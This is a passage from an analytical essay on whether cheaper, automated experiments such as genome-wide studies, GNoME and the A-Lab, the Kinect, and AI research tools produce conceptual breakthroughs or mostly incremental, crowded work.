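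Well-studied genes are more important on average, but not by enough to explain the gap in attention. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as links to traits in association studies, but received 13 times as much attention. A model could predict much of the variation in papers per gene from properties that had made some genes easier to study in the 1980s and 1990s, such as a gene's length and how much protein it makes. Adding the number of papers on similar genes in animals and microbes made the predictions far better. Even government grants meant for exploratory research mostly funded work on well-studied genes.

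Association studies find neglected genes. Tranchero used records from 1980 to 2016 to compare the gene-disease links introduced by these studies with those from candidate-gene studies. The links from association studies were 154% more likely to involve an understudied gene and led to more follow-up research on average. For genes that scientists already understood well, though, links from candidate-gene studies led to more follow-up.

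Researchers often drop neglected genes after genome-wide assays have identified them. Richardson and colleagues, in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, note that about 44% of the genes associated with Alzheimer's disease have never appeared in the title or summary of a scientific article. Researchers may regard familiar genes as safer for their careers, or lack the tools to study others. However, Stoeger and colleagues found that single-gene papers citing large-scale studies covered less familiar genes than other single-gene papers did, so the new data may have had some influence on what researchers chose to study.

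Tranchero also argues that a search like this can work only when researchers have a well-defined set of possibilities, an agreed measure of promise and data that predict it. Human genetics meets these conditions because there are only about 19,000 protein-coding genes to link to known diseases. He warns that such a search will do little to help invent technologies that do not combine existing components.

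### What companies did with the maps

In 2011 the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public project, published a survey of mutations in hundreds of ovarian tumours. The survey highlighted the role of the BRCA genes, already known for their role in breast cancer. Companies were testing drugs called PARP inhibitors in breast cancer patients with BRCA mutations, and the survey suggested that the same drugs might help treat ovarian cancer. US regulators approved one of them, olaparib, for some ovarian cancer patients in 2014.

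Kao (2023), in *Charted Territory*, studied whether such maps changed what companies did, using 168 large mapping studies and 30,223 gene-cancer pairs between 2004 and 2016. For each pair, she checked whether phase 2 trials became more likely after a study disclosed a mutation, compared with other genes in the same cancer. The yearly chance of a privately funded trial rose by 0.94 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, an increase of about 66%.

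The increase was disproportionately in trials of drugs that companies had already tested or sold for other uses. Such trials can help patients a great deal, but most would count as incremental because they extend a known mechanism to another disease. Kao estimated that $2 billion spent on mapping led to about four additional cancer drugs. Companies also became more likely to continue with promising drugs and drop weak ones, which suggests that the maps improved their decisions.

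Early success can also narrow a search. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) found that diseases with promising early genetic targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts failed.

Other companies followed genetic leads that turned out to be wrong. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) tracked patents on gene-disease pairs. The average number of patent applications more than doubled after an association study reported a link, but over a third of the applications were for links that later, larger studies failed to confirm. By that measure, 12 of the 14 new links in an average paper were false positives. The high share may be partly because the main public catalogue of association studies also lists results that miss the strict statistical threshold.

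Companies that had never published research on the gene reacted most strongly to the new links and were the most likely to pursue false ones. Those that had studied the gene before, even for another disease, made fewer investments and chose better targets. Tranchero's further tests suggest that the advantage came from understanding the underlying biology, since the number of a company's earlier papers or investments did not explain the difference.

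## Materials science and the self-driving laboratory

Materials scientists have far too many candidate materials to test them all, whereas geneticists can check every human gene for links to a disease. *In Pursuit of the Exceptional* (Schrier, Norquist and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are about 10 billion chemically plausible inorganic compounds of four elements. The main database of known inorganic crystals, the ICSD, holds on the order of 100,000 compounds.

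### Three ways to test more materials

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have been able to make many compositions on a single sample. In this combinatorial method, a machine deposits thin layers of different ingredients through masks that cover part of a chip, then heats the chip so that the layers react. If each mask covers a different half of the sites, seven masks give 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 mixtures. In 1995 Xiao-Dong Xiang, Peter Schultz and colleagues in Berkeley made copper oxides this way and found superconducting films, which carry electricity without resistance. Chemists already knew those superconductors, so the experiment showed that the method worked but did not produce a new material. Combinatorial methods can now make up to 10,000 materials a day, though no single technique can make every kind.

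Density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, estimates a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms, without needing a physical sample. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. For example, if the compounds A<sub>3</sub>B and AB<sub>3</sub> each have an energy of −0.30 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements, an equal mixture of the two has the same composition as AB and an energy of −0.30. AB is stable if its calculated energy is −0.40, but at −0.20 it should tend to break down into the mixture. If it is stable, later candidates are compared with it too. Researchers call the boundary formed by the stable compounds the convex hull. Public databases built from such calculations now each list around 100,000 predicted stable compounds, according to *Experimental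 Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026).

A self-driving laboratory runs and analyses physical experiments, and uses the results to choose the next ones. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes it from an "AI Scientist", which would also form and revise hypotheses or theories. Chemistry World (2024) reported that the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, performed 21 experiments a day in its first published run. For comparison, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Infrastructure First*, estimate that a chemist making organic molecules by hand rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day.

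### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME is the largest of the computational searches. It generates candidate crystals, many of them by swapping elements in known ones, and uses a neural network to estimate which are stable. The developers check the most promising candidates with DFT calculations and retrain the network on the results before the next round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the 2023 paper on GNoME, reports that decades of laboratory work had identified about 20,000 stable crystals and that earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to those in the earlier databases. Many of them were unstable relative to other new structures, which left about 380,000 on the new convex hull.

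In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri argued that an important prediction should be credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three. They picked ten of the 384,870 stable structures at random and found that each had a close counterpart in the ICSD. More than 41,000 of the structures contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes them unlikely to be useful in products. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) confirms that GNoME's novelty lies mostly in its combinations of elements. In a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals, only 3.6% used a set of elements found in any ICSD compound reported since 1980, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar proportions.

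Many of the crystals may not exist in the form predicted. The calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, with each element in fixed positions. In a real crystal, similar elements often share positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. When equal numbers of two elements mix at random, the added entropy lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.018 eV, so an ordered arrangement is favoured only if disorder would raise the energy by more than this per position.

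*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports how much scrambling raised the energy of 23 GNoME crystals. The median increase was 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV for ten crystals from experiments. The 23 came from a group that had already failed a plausibility test, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Cheetham and Seshadri's figures on symmetry suggest that it is widespread. Giving similar atoms separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which together cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it covers 1% of them.

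DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by every claim in the paper. It said it had deliberately put new elements into known structures, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Aykol (2024), a DeepMind researcher, gave the number as 736 in a presentation. These syntheses are good evidence that many of the predictions are credible, but weaker evidence that GNoME speeds up discovery, because scientists who made a compound independently did not need GNoME to find it. Aykol also mentioned a case in which chemists used the predictions to help make new chlorides. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's developers, was more cautious by September 2024. Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024) reports him saying that AI might be better at optimising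 known materials than at finding new ones.

### The A-Lab and its correction

Researchers with a list of stable crystals still have to work out how to make them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had taken on this step and made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

For each target, a program trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and another chose a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, so software could estimate which compounds the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the product, a third program used the reactions seen so far to suggest a different recipe. The laboratory tested 353 recipes, and about 30% produced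 their targets. Most of the successes came from recipes that imitated published ones.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed all 43 reported products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They classed 36 of the products as claimed successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

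- In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very poorly.
- In eight, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 24, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the ordering was real.
- In three, the compound was correctly identified but already known.

Their analysis of Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> shows how they told the difference. The predicted crystal had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would have produced extra X-ray peaks, but those peaks were missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the width of the repeating unit shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way down that range, as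 would a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had replied to an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. As Chemistry World reported, he posted extra data to support the claim that the laboratory had made its target materials. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

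In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the X-ray data by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and its title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer includes the word "novel". The corrected paper counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success, though Leeman and colleagues would usually regard such a version as a different and already known compound.

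Even after the correction, the A-Lab remains a real achievement in automation, since robots planned and carried out syntheses that often worked. But the correction withdraws the claim that would have made the run evidence of faster discovery. The episode also shows how an error in one quick test can go uncaught by the next. The calculations ignored disorder, and the software that checked the products often failed to detect it.

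Di Gianluca and colleagues tested database predictions more strictly in November 2026. They chose 34 three-element compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together and examined the products. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure that nobody had reported before. A fourth had a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure. The team used only one method of synthesis, so some of the predicted structures that did not appear might form under different conditions.

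In an older study that they describe, Gautier and colleagues had much more success with a narrower search. They looked at a single chemical family, in which chemists already had a good sense of what would be stable, and compared each candidate with its known competitors. Of the 16 new compounds they tried to make, 15 formed as predicted. The two success rates, 94% and 9%, come from different kinds of compounds, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the better method. The comparison still fits the argument that predictive validity matters more than the number of candidates.

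Chemists can also improve how they choose which predicted crystals to try to make. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) scored crystals on how likely a laboratory was to be able to make them, rather than on stability alone. They made seven of 16 targets in three days, but Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven were already known.

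### Where three classes of material came from

Even a compound that is both new and real usually belongs to a familiar class. Copper-oxide superconductors, graphene and halide perovskite solar cells each opened a new line of research, so how they were discovered is a better test of whether throughput leads to breakthroughs.

Before 1986, most researchers looked for superconductors among metals, especially alloys of niobium and vanadium. Ceramics are generally insulators, but as Schrier and colleagues recount, several groups had found weak superconductivity in oxides, and Bernard Raveau's group had made a copper oxide that conducted like a metal. These reports led Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM in Zurich to test an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper, which superconducted at 28 kelvin. Others soon found a related oxide that superconducted at 93 kelvin, a temperature liquid nitrogen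 can reach, and a decade of incremental improvement followed.

A search guided by past data would probably have missed the copper-oxide superconductors. Schrier and colleagues report that machine-learning models trained without any copper oxides predict that these materials are below-average superconductors. A search that instead chose the compounds whose predicted properties were most uncertain found high-temperature superconductors, including copper oxides, in about a third of the experiments that a random search needed. An automated search can reach an unexpected class of materials if its designers reward exploration.

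Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, came from a simple experiment. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and colleagues in Manchester peeled layers off graphite with sticky tape and found the thinnest flakes under an ordinary microscope. Physicists had calculated some of the sheet's properties in 1947, but many doubted that it could exist by itself.

Halide perovskites entered solar research in 2009, when Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan used them in place of the dye in an existing type of solar cell. The best of these cells turned 3.8% of the light into electricity, and they soon broke down. In 2012 other groups replaced the cell's liquid with a solid and reached about 10%, which drew many more researchers into the field. The best cells now exceed 26%.

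High-throughput methods played no obvious part in any of the three discoveries, but they helped later. The Berkeley team made its library of copper oxides nine years after Bednorz and Müller's result. In 2018 a group in Tokyo described a robot that could find 400 single-layer flakes of graphene an hour. Schrier and colleagues list the stability of halide alloys among the properties that researchers have optimised with machine learning. They argue that such methods work best when small changes in a recipe cause small changes in the result, so that researchers can use each result to choose the next experiment. But compounds similar to an exceptional material may give no hint that it exists.

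These three cases are famous, and combinatorial methods did not yet exist when Bednorz and Müller made their discovery, so they can't show that throughput never leads to a new class of materials. But more experiments on known materials might have helped. Graphite is an ancient material, chemists had made the halide perovskites by 1978, and an oxide of lanthanum, strontium and copper was known to be a metallic conductor before anyone cooled it enough to find that it superconducts. This fits Cheetham and Seshadri's view that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring known compounds.

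A laboratory that routinely cooled every known metallic oxide and measured its resistance might have found high-temperature superconductivity before 1986, without any theory that pointed to ceramics. This is the strongest argument for running more experiments in materials science, but it depends on measuring more properties rather than listing more compounds. Leslie Schoop, one of the A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of some 50,000 known inorganic crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri still welcomed the prospect of a much longer list, because it would give researchers more compounds to explore.

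### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). People still decide what it investigates, and a jammed rack can stop it until a graduate student answers the alert. Governments are paying for more such laboratories. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million automated system at a national laboratory in Washington state.

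The clearest results so far are improvements on a measure that people chose in advance. In one useful but incremental result, an OpenAI agent directed robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks through more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, which gives him an interest in that view, but it also builds automated laboratories.

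No autonomous laboratory appears to have produced a new class of material yet, though the A-Lab has been running for only about three years. Its team hopes to learn more about why syntheses succeed. The first run recorded 88 different reactions between pairs of substances, and a new furnace will let researchers observe reactions as they happen instead of only the finished product. If the data led to a general way of predicting how to make a crystal, that would be a conceptual breakthrough in method.

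In some recent work, people supply a concept and the computer searches for examples of it. *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* describes how MIT researchers forced AI models to generate crystals with particular geometric lattices that physicists associate with unusual quantum behaviour. They generated millions of candidates and made two of them. "We just need one really good material," said Mingda Li, one of the researchers.

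The closest result to a new explanation comes from software rather than a robotic laboratory. The 2026 study on scrambling GNoME's crystals presents its plausibility tests as laws that an AI system discovered autonomously. One test flags crystals with too many distinct kinds of position. This is consistent with the chemist Linus Pauling's 1929 rule that crystals tend to contain few different kinds of component. The new law makes Pauling's idea more precise and useful for screening, but it is too early to say whether it will change how chemists explain crystals.

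A widely cited finding that AI sped up materials discovery inside a company should not count as evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in November 2024 that scientists at a large unnamed American firm discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. Popular accounts such as Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* have presented the paper as evidence.

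## How cheap experiments change the questions researchers ask

The robotic laboratories worked mainly on questions people had already chosen. But researchers who can run more experiments may also start asking different questions. That change could contribute more to conceptual breakthroughs than the extra experiments do.

### Exploration and exploitation

Anyone who chooses repeatedly among uncertain options has to balance exploitation against exploration. Exploitation means using the option that has worked best so far, as when a chemist adjusts the recipe of a known catalyst. Exploration means trying an option of unknown value, partly to learn whether it is better, as when a chemist tests an unfamiliar family of compounds.

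Cheaper experiments could shift this balance in either direction. They might make riskier ideas worth testing. An idea with a chance *q* of success and a payoff *V* is worth testing if *qV* exceeds the cost of the test. If success would be worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000, an idea needs more than a 5% chance of success to be worth testing. If the cost falls to $500, it needs only more than a one in 2,000 chance.

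Automation rarely cuts the cost of testing all ideas equally. Suppose a familiar question and an unfamiliar one each cost $50,000 to test, and automation cuts the cost of the familiar one to $500 because good data and standard equipment already exist for it. The unfamiliar question still costs $50,000, but a researcher who pursues it now gives up 100 familiar tests instead of one. She may end up exploring unfamiliar questions less than she did when all experiments were expensive.

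### A cheap tool for outsiders

Some of the best evidence that cheap tools encourage exploration comes from the Kinect, a sensor Microsoft released in November 2010 that let people control its Xbox video game console by moving their bodies. Within about a week, a Spanish student had written software that connected it to other devices, and researchers began to use it as an instrument.

Before the Kinect, researchers who wanted a machine to follow movement had to write complicated software to work out depth and motion from camera images. The Kinect did much of this automatically and cost $150, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for an earlier type of 3D camera. Microsoft had not intended the sensor for research and at first opposed the hackers, so scientists could hardly have planned for it.

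Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used this surprise to estimate how automation changes research. They compared publication records from the four years before the launch with those from the four years after, using a large database of computer science and electrical engineering papers. They studied 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 outsiders, who first did so afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar numbers of papers and co-authors and a similar range of topics before 2011.

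The estimated effect is each group's change minus its matches' change. The outsiders' average output, for example, rose from 1.07 to 1.68 papers a year, while their matches' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02. To track subject matter, Furman and Teodoridis used software that sorted each year's abstracts into about 50 topics based on which words tended to appear together. Their measure of new topics gives more weight to topics further from a researcher's work in the previous year.

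| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Topics covered per year | +8% | +65% | +36% |
| New topics, weighted by distance | +7% | +66% | +22% |

One outsider who had worked on sound waves began developing ways to detect seizures in infants from audio and video. An insider adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. Among the insiders, those who had specialised most in motion sensing broadened their research the most.

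The figures for outsiders probably overstate the Kinect's effect. Furman and Teodoridis defined outsiders as researchers who took up motion sensing after the launch, so every outsider had changed topic. Researchers who considered the Kinect but kept their old topics could end up in the comparison group. Someone who writes ten papers also has more chances to include one on motion sensing than someone who writes two, so outsiders could look more productive even if the sensor had made no difference. The results for insiders are more reliable because insiders qualified through work published before the launch. The effects on them are positive but modest.

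Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate the effect of automation from that of the low price or the publicity. Also, the topics they measured were new to each researcher but not necessarily to the field. If a thousand people take up motion sensing at once, each has branched out, but the field as a whole may have become more crowded.

### Why a decent result can end a search

A group can explore too little even when each member chooses sensibly. Hoelzemann and colleagues call one version of this problem the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who searches under a lamp post because the light is better there.

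In one example from their model, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 20% chance of being worth 15, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Everyone chooses twice, and after the first round they all see the results and can copy the best project at full value. If they know nothing at the start, they do best by trying all five projects, and each researcher earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

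Now suppose all five researchers know from the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth only 3.6 on average, so a researcher who tries one gives up 2.4 in the first round. She has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would earn her an extra 9 in the second round. That adds 1.8 to her expected earnings, less than the 2.4 she gives up. But the other four could copy her discovery, so the expected gain for the whole group is five times as large, or 9. Because none of them shares in the others' gains, all five choose the known project twice and earn 12 each, which is less than they could expect to earn if they hadn't known its value.

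Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who played an online game in groups of five. In each round the players chose among five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond, the most valuable gem. In some rounds everyone learned at the start what one mountain contained.

Revealing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that groups explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with rounds in which players had no information. It also made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond in rounds that had at least one, and lowered average earnings by 5%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond raised earnings because everyone could go straight to it.

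Competition among players weakened the effect. In rounds where only the first three players to choose a gem could profit from it, revealing a ruby still cut exploration by about 20 percentage points but no longer reduced earnings. When only one player could profit from each gem, revealing a ruby had no significant effect.

The history of Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, follows the same pattern. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which then attracted much of the research. Scientists did not identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, the early leads were weak by contrast, so scientists searched more widely and found the gene in 1991. Two diseases are little evidence, but Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate from their larger sample that an early discovery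 of middling value delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average.

Cheap experiments will probably produce many results like the ruby, good enough to build on but not the best available. However, the players had to give up a turn with the ruby to explore. A laboratory that can afford to pursue a known success and test a long shot at the same time loses much less by exploring. Hoelzemann and colleagues did not vary how much players gave up to explore, so their experiment can't show how much the streetlight effect would shrink if tests were cheaper.

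### Crowding around data and successful methods

When analysis takes less effort, scientists may move towards whatever is easiest to analyse. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for this shift in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to detect the use of AI from titles and abstracts, and it flagged 310,957 papers (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not.

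To measure the range of topics, they used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers with similar content lie close together. For a batch of papers at positions *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with average position *c*,

knowledge extent = the largest distance between *c* and any *p*<sub>i</sub>.

The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for the other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on similar topics without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think the most likely reason for the narrower range is the availability of data. Scientists used AI more where data were plentiful, whereas a topic's funding and earlier impact had almost no connection with how much they used it.

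The scientists in this study chose whether to use AI, and those who used it may already have been more ambitious or had better resources. The gap in output remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The comparison of topics has a similar problem, because AI suits subjects with plenty of data, and papers on those subjects might have resembled each other anyway.

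The 4.63% figure also compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed over time. If AI users add papers in a few popular areas while other researchers' work doesn't change, the total range of topics stays the same.

Hao and colleagues left out computer science, the field that develops AI methods. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers shared each keyword each year. They then calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For example, if one of four keywords appears in 70 papers and the other three in 10 each, the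 coefficient is 0.45.

The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 even after an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It began to rise in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and reached 0.33 within eight years. From 2017 to 2025, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Lu and colleagues also report that 54% of researchers' moves between areas of computer science were into AI. That is only slightly above 50%, the share for people who move back and forth between AI and another area.

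In a second analysis, Lu and colleagues treated each noun as an idea. They counted a noun as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns jumped after both AlexNet and the transformer, then declined each time. The number of nouns in use rose to a higher level after each breakthrough but later dropped below the fitted growth curve, more steeply after the transformer. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough uses up more of the variety that the next one would need.

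The evidence that attention narrowed is stronger than the evidence for this conclusion. Researchers can describe a new idea in old words or give an old idea a new name, so new nouns are a crude measure of new ideas. Some of the increase in concentration may reflect AI's larger share of the field rather than less variety within AI. In fact, AI produced new nouns at a higher rate than the rest of computer science.

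Lu and colleagues don't test whether a narrower field takes longer to reach its next breakthrough, and their three cases are hardly enough to do so. They date AlexNet, the transformer and large language models to about 2012, 2017 and 2022, so the intervals have not lengthened so far. They say the period since 2022 is too short for firm conclusions. They also accept that some convergence would be expected in what Kuhn called normal science.

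The study also did not measure the cost of experiments. The transformer might have drawn researchers in simply because it worked so well. James Evans co-wrote this study, the one by Hao and colleagues, and the earlier paper on slowed progress in large fields, so the three are not fully independent.

### More ideas than tests

AI also makes ideas easier to generate, which can leave researchers with more of them than they can test. In a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, researchers saved about seven hours a week, and nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on conversations with ten Google DeepMind staff, describes the same imbalance, in which AI agents can propose explanations within days but cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works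 on Google's hypothesis-generating AI co-scientist, told R&D World that the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

A backlog of ideas can push a laboratory towards exploiting what it already knows. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month will test most of its long shots if it has twelve ideas, but if it has 200, each long shot competes with many safer ideas for the same ten places. If the laboratory ranks ideas by their chance of success, it will keep postponing the risky ones. It might test some of them if it ranked ideas by how valuable a success would be. The agents' own suggestions involve a similar trade-off. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution tend to stay close to what is known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes.

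AI might also help researchers choose what to test. Gary Peltz at Stanford University picked two existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and Google's co-scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of co-scientist's did. Five drugs are too few for a fair comparison, and the account comes from Google.

Having robots carry out experiments also changes how researchers think. For *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) interviewed nine people who build, run or use biofoundries, highly automated biology laboratories. The interviewees said that less of their creative effort went into handling materials and more into designing experiments, predicting problems and interpreting results. A researcher working at a bench can adjust an experiment as it goes along, but one using the robots has to decide on the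 timing, the materials and the response to likely problems before the run begins.

She also sees and touches less of the experiment. When a run fails, she may have to work out the cause from digital records and conversations with the staff. A researcher who never handles the dishes may be less likely to notice something like Fleming's mould.

The interviewees disagreed about which parts of the work count as science. The head of a commercial biofoundry considered planning the experiment and analysing the data to be the science, and regarded the steps in between as execution. Others considered making an experiment run reliably on a robot an intellectual achievement. Two of them explained that researchers first have to get a procedure working by hand. With robots, repeating or varying an experiment therefore takes much less work than trying a new kind, which favours exploitation over exploration.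 But only four of the nine interviewees were end-users, and Tian and Sterman did not compare the questions people pursued before and after they started using a biofoundry.

### What tips the balance

Cheap experiments seem most likely to encourage exploration when they also make unfamiliar work easier to take up. The Kinect let people without specialist training enter a new area. Genetic association studies covered familiar and neglected genes at the same cost, although researchers often dropped the neglected ones afterwards. By contrast, AI analysis helps most where data are already plentiful, and a biofoundry helps most once a procedure works.

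The balance also depends on how much scientists can gain by following others. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects in science receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that reached the finding first. Such a small penalty for coming second gives scientists good reason to let someone else take the risk. Funders could change this by paying for exploration directly, including failed attempts.

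AI research has features that favour each outcome. Coding agents resemble the Kinect because they can help a researcher write code for a network design she has never worked with. But an improvement to the transformer is like the revealed ruby, a fairly safe gain that makes an untested design less attractive. A company with spare research compute can try both. If its processors are already fully used, it has to cancel a likely improvement for every untested design it tries.

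## What small AI experiments and automated design search have yielded

AI researchers ran experiments in bulk before coding agents existed. From 2016, Google ran programs that designed neural networks on hundreds of processors at a time, and a single search could test more than ten thousand designs. These searches found some useful improvements, but the transformer came from a few people working on translation.

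### What makes AI experiments easy to automate

An AI experiment runs entirely in software, so a researcher can copy it exactly and score it automatically. Researchers don't have to identify a neural network after training it, whereas the A-Lab's software sometimes misidentified the materials its robots had made. Trying an unfamiliar network design also requires only new code, while a chemist who moves to an unfamiliar family of materials may need a different furnace.

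Random noise can still distort the results of small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with recipes published in different years. The NeoX recipe scored higher than the older GPT-2 recipe on multiple-choice tests at smaller training budgets, but lower at the largest. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the tests caused this reversal, because NeoX still predicted unseen text better.

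A method can also do worse in a comparison because nobody has found the right settings for it. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent trained transformers much worse than Adam, a rule that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which better settings almost closed the gap. An agent that gives every idea one quick run will discard some good ideas for this reason, though agents could instead use their extra runs to tune each idea.

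### When the ranking reverses

More runs and better tuning don't help if the best method for a small model is not the best for a large one. Suppose method A has an error of 4*C*<sup>−0.05</sup> and method B an error of 5*C*<sup>−0.07</sup>, where *C* is the training compute in multiples of the smallest run. In the smallest run, B's error is 25% higher. The curves cross when *C*<sup>0.02</sup> = 5/4, so B has the lower error only once *C* exceeds 1.25<sup>50</sup>, or about 70,000. At 100 times the smallest run, B's error is still 14% higher, so a program that keeps only the current best method would reject it, while a researcher who plotted both curves would see the gap narrowing.

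In 2020, for example, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared the transformer on image recognition with convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. When they trained both on 1.3 million images, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million images, their largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, while BiT-L, a large convolutional network trained on the same images, reached 87.54% and took about four times as much compute to train. The built-in assumption helps when examples are scarce, but a network can learn such patterns from enough examples.

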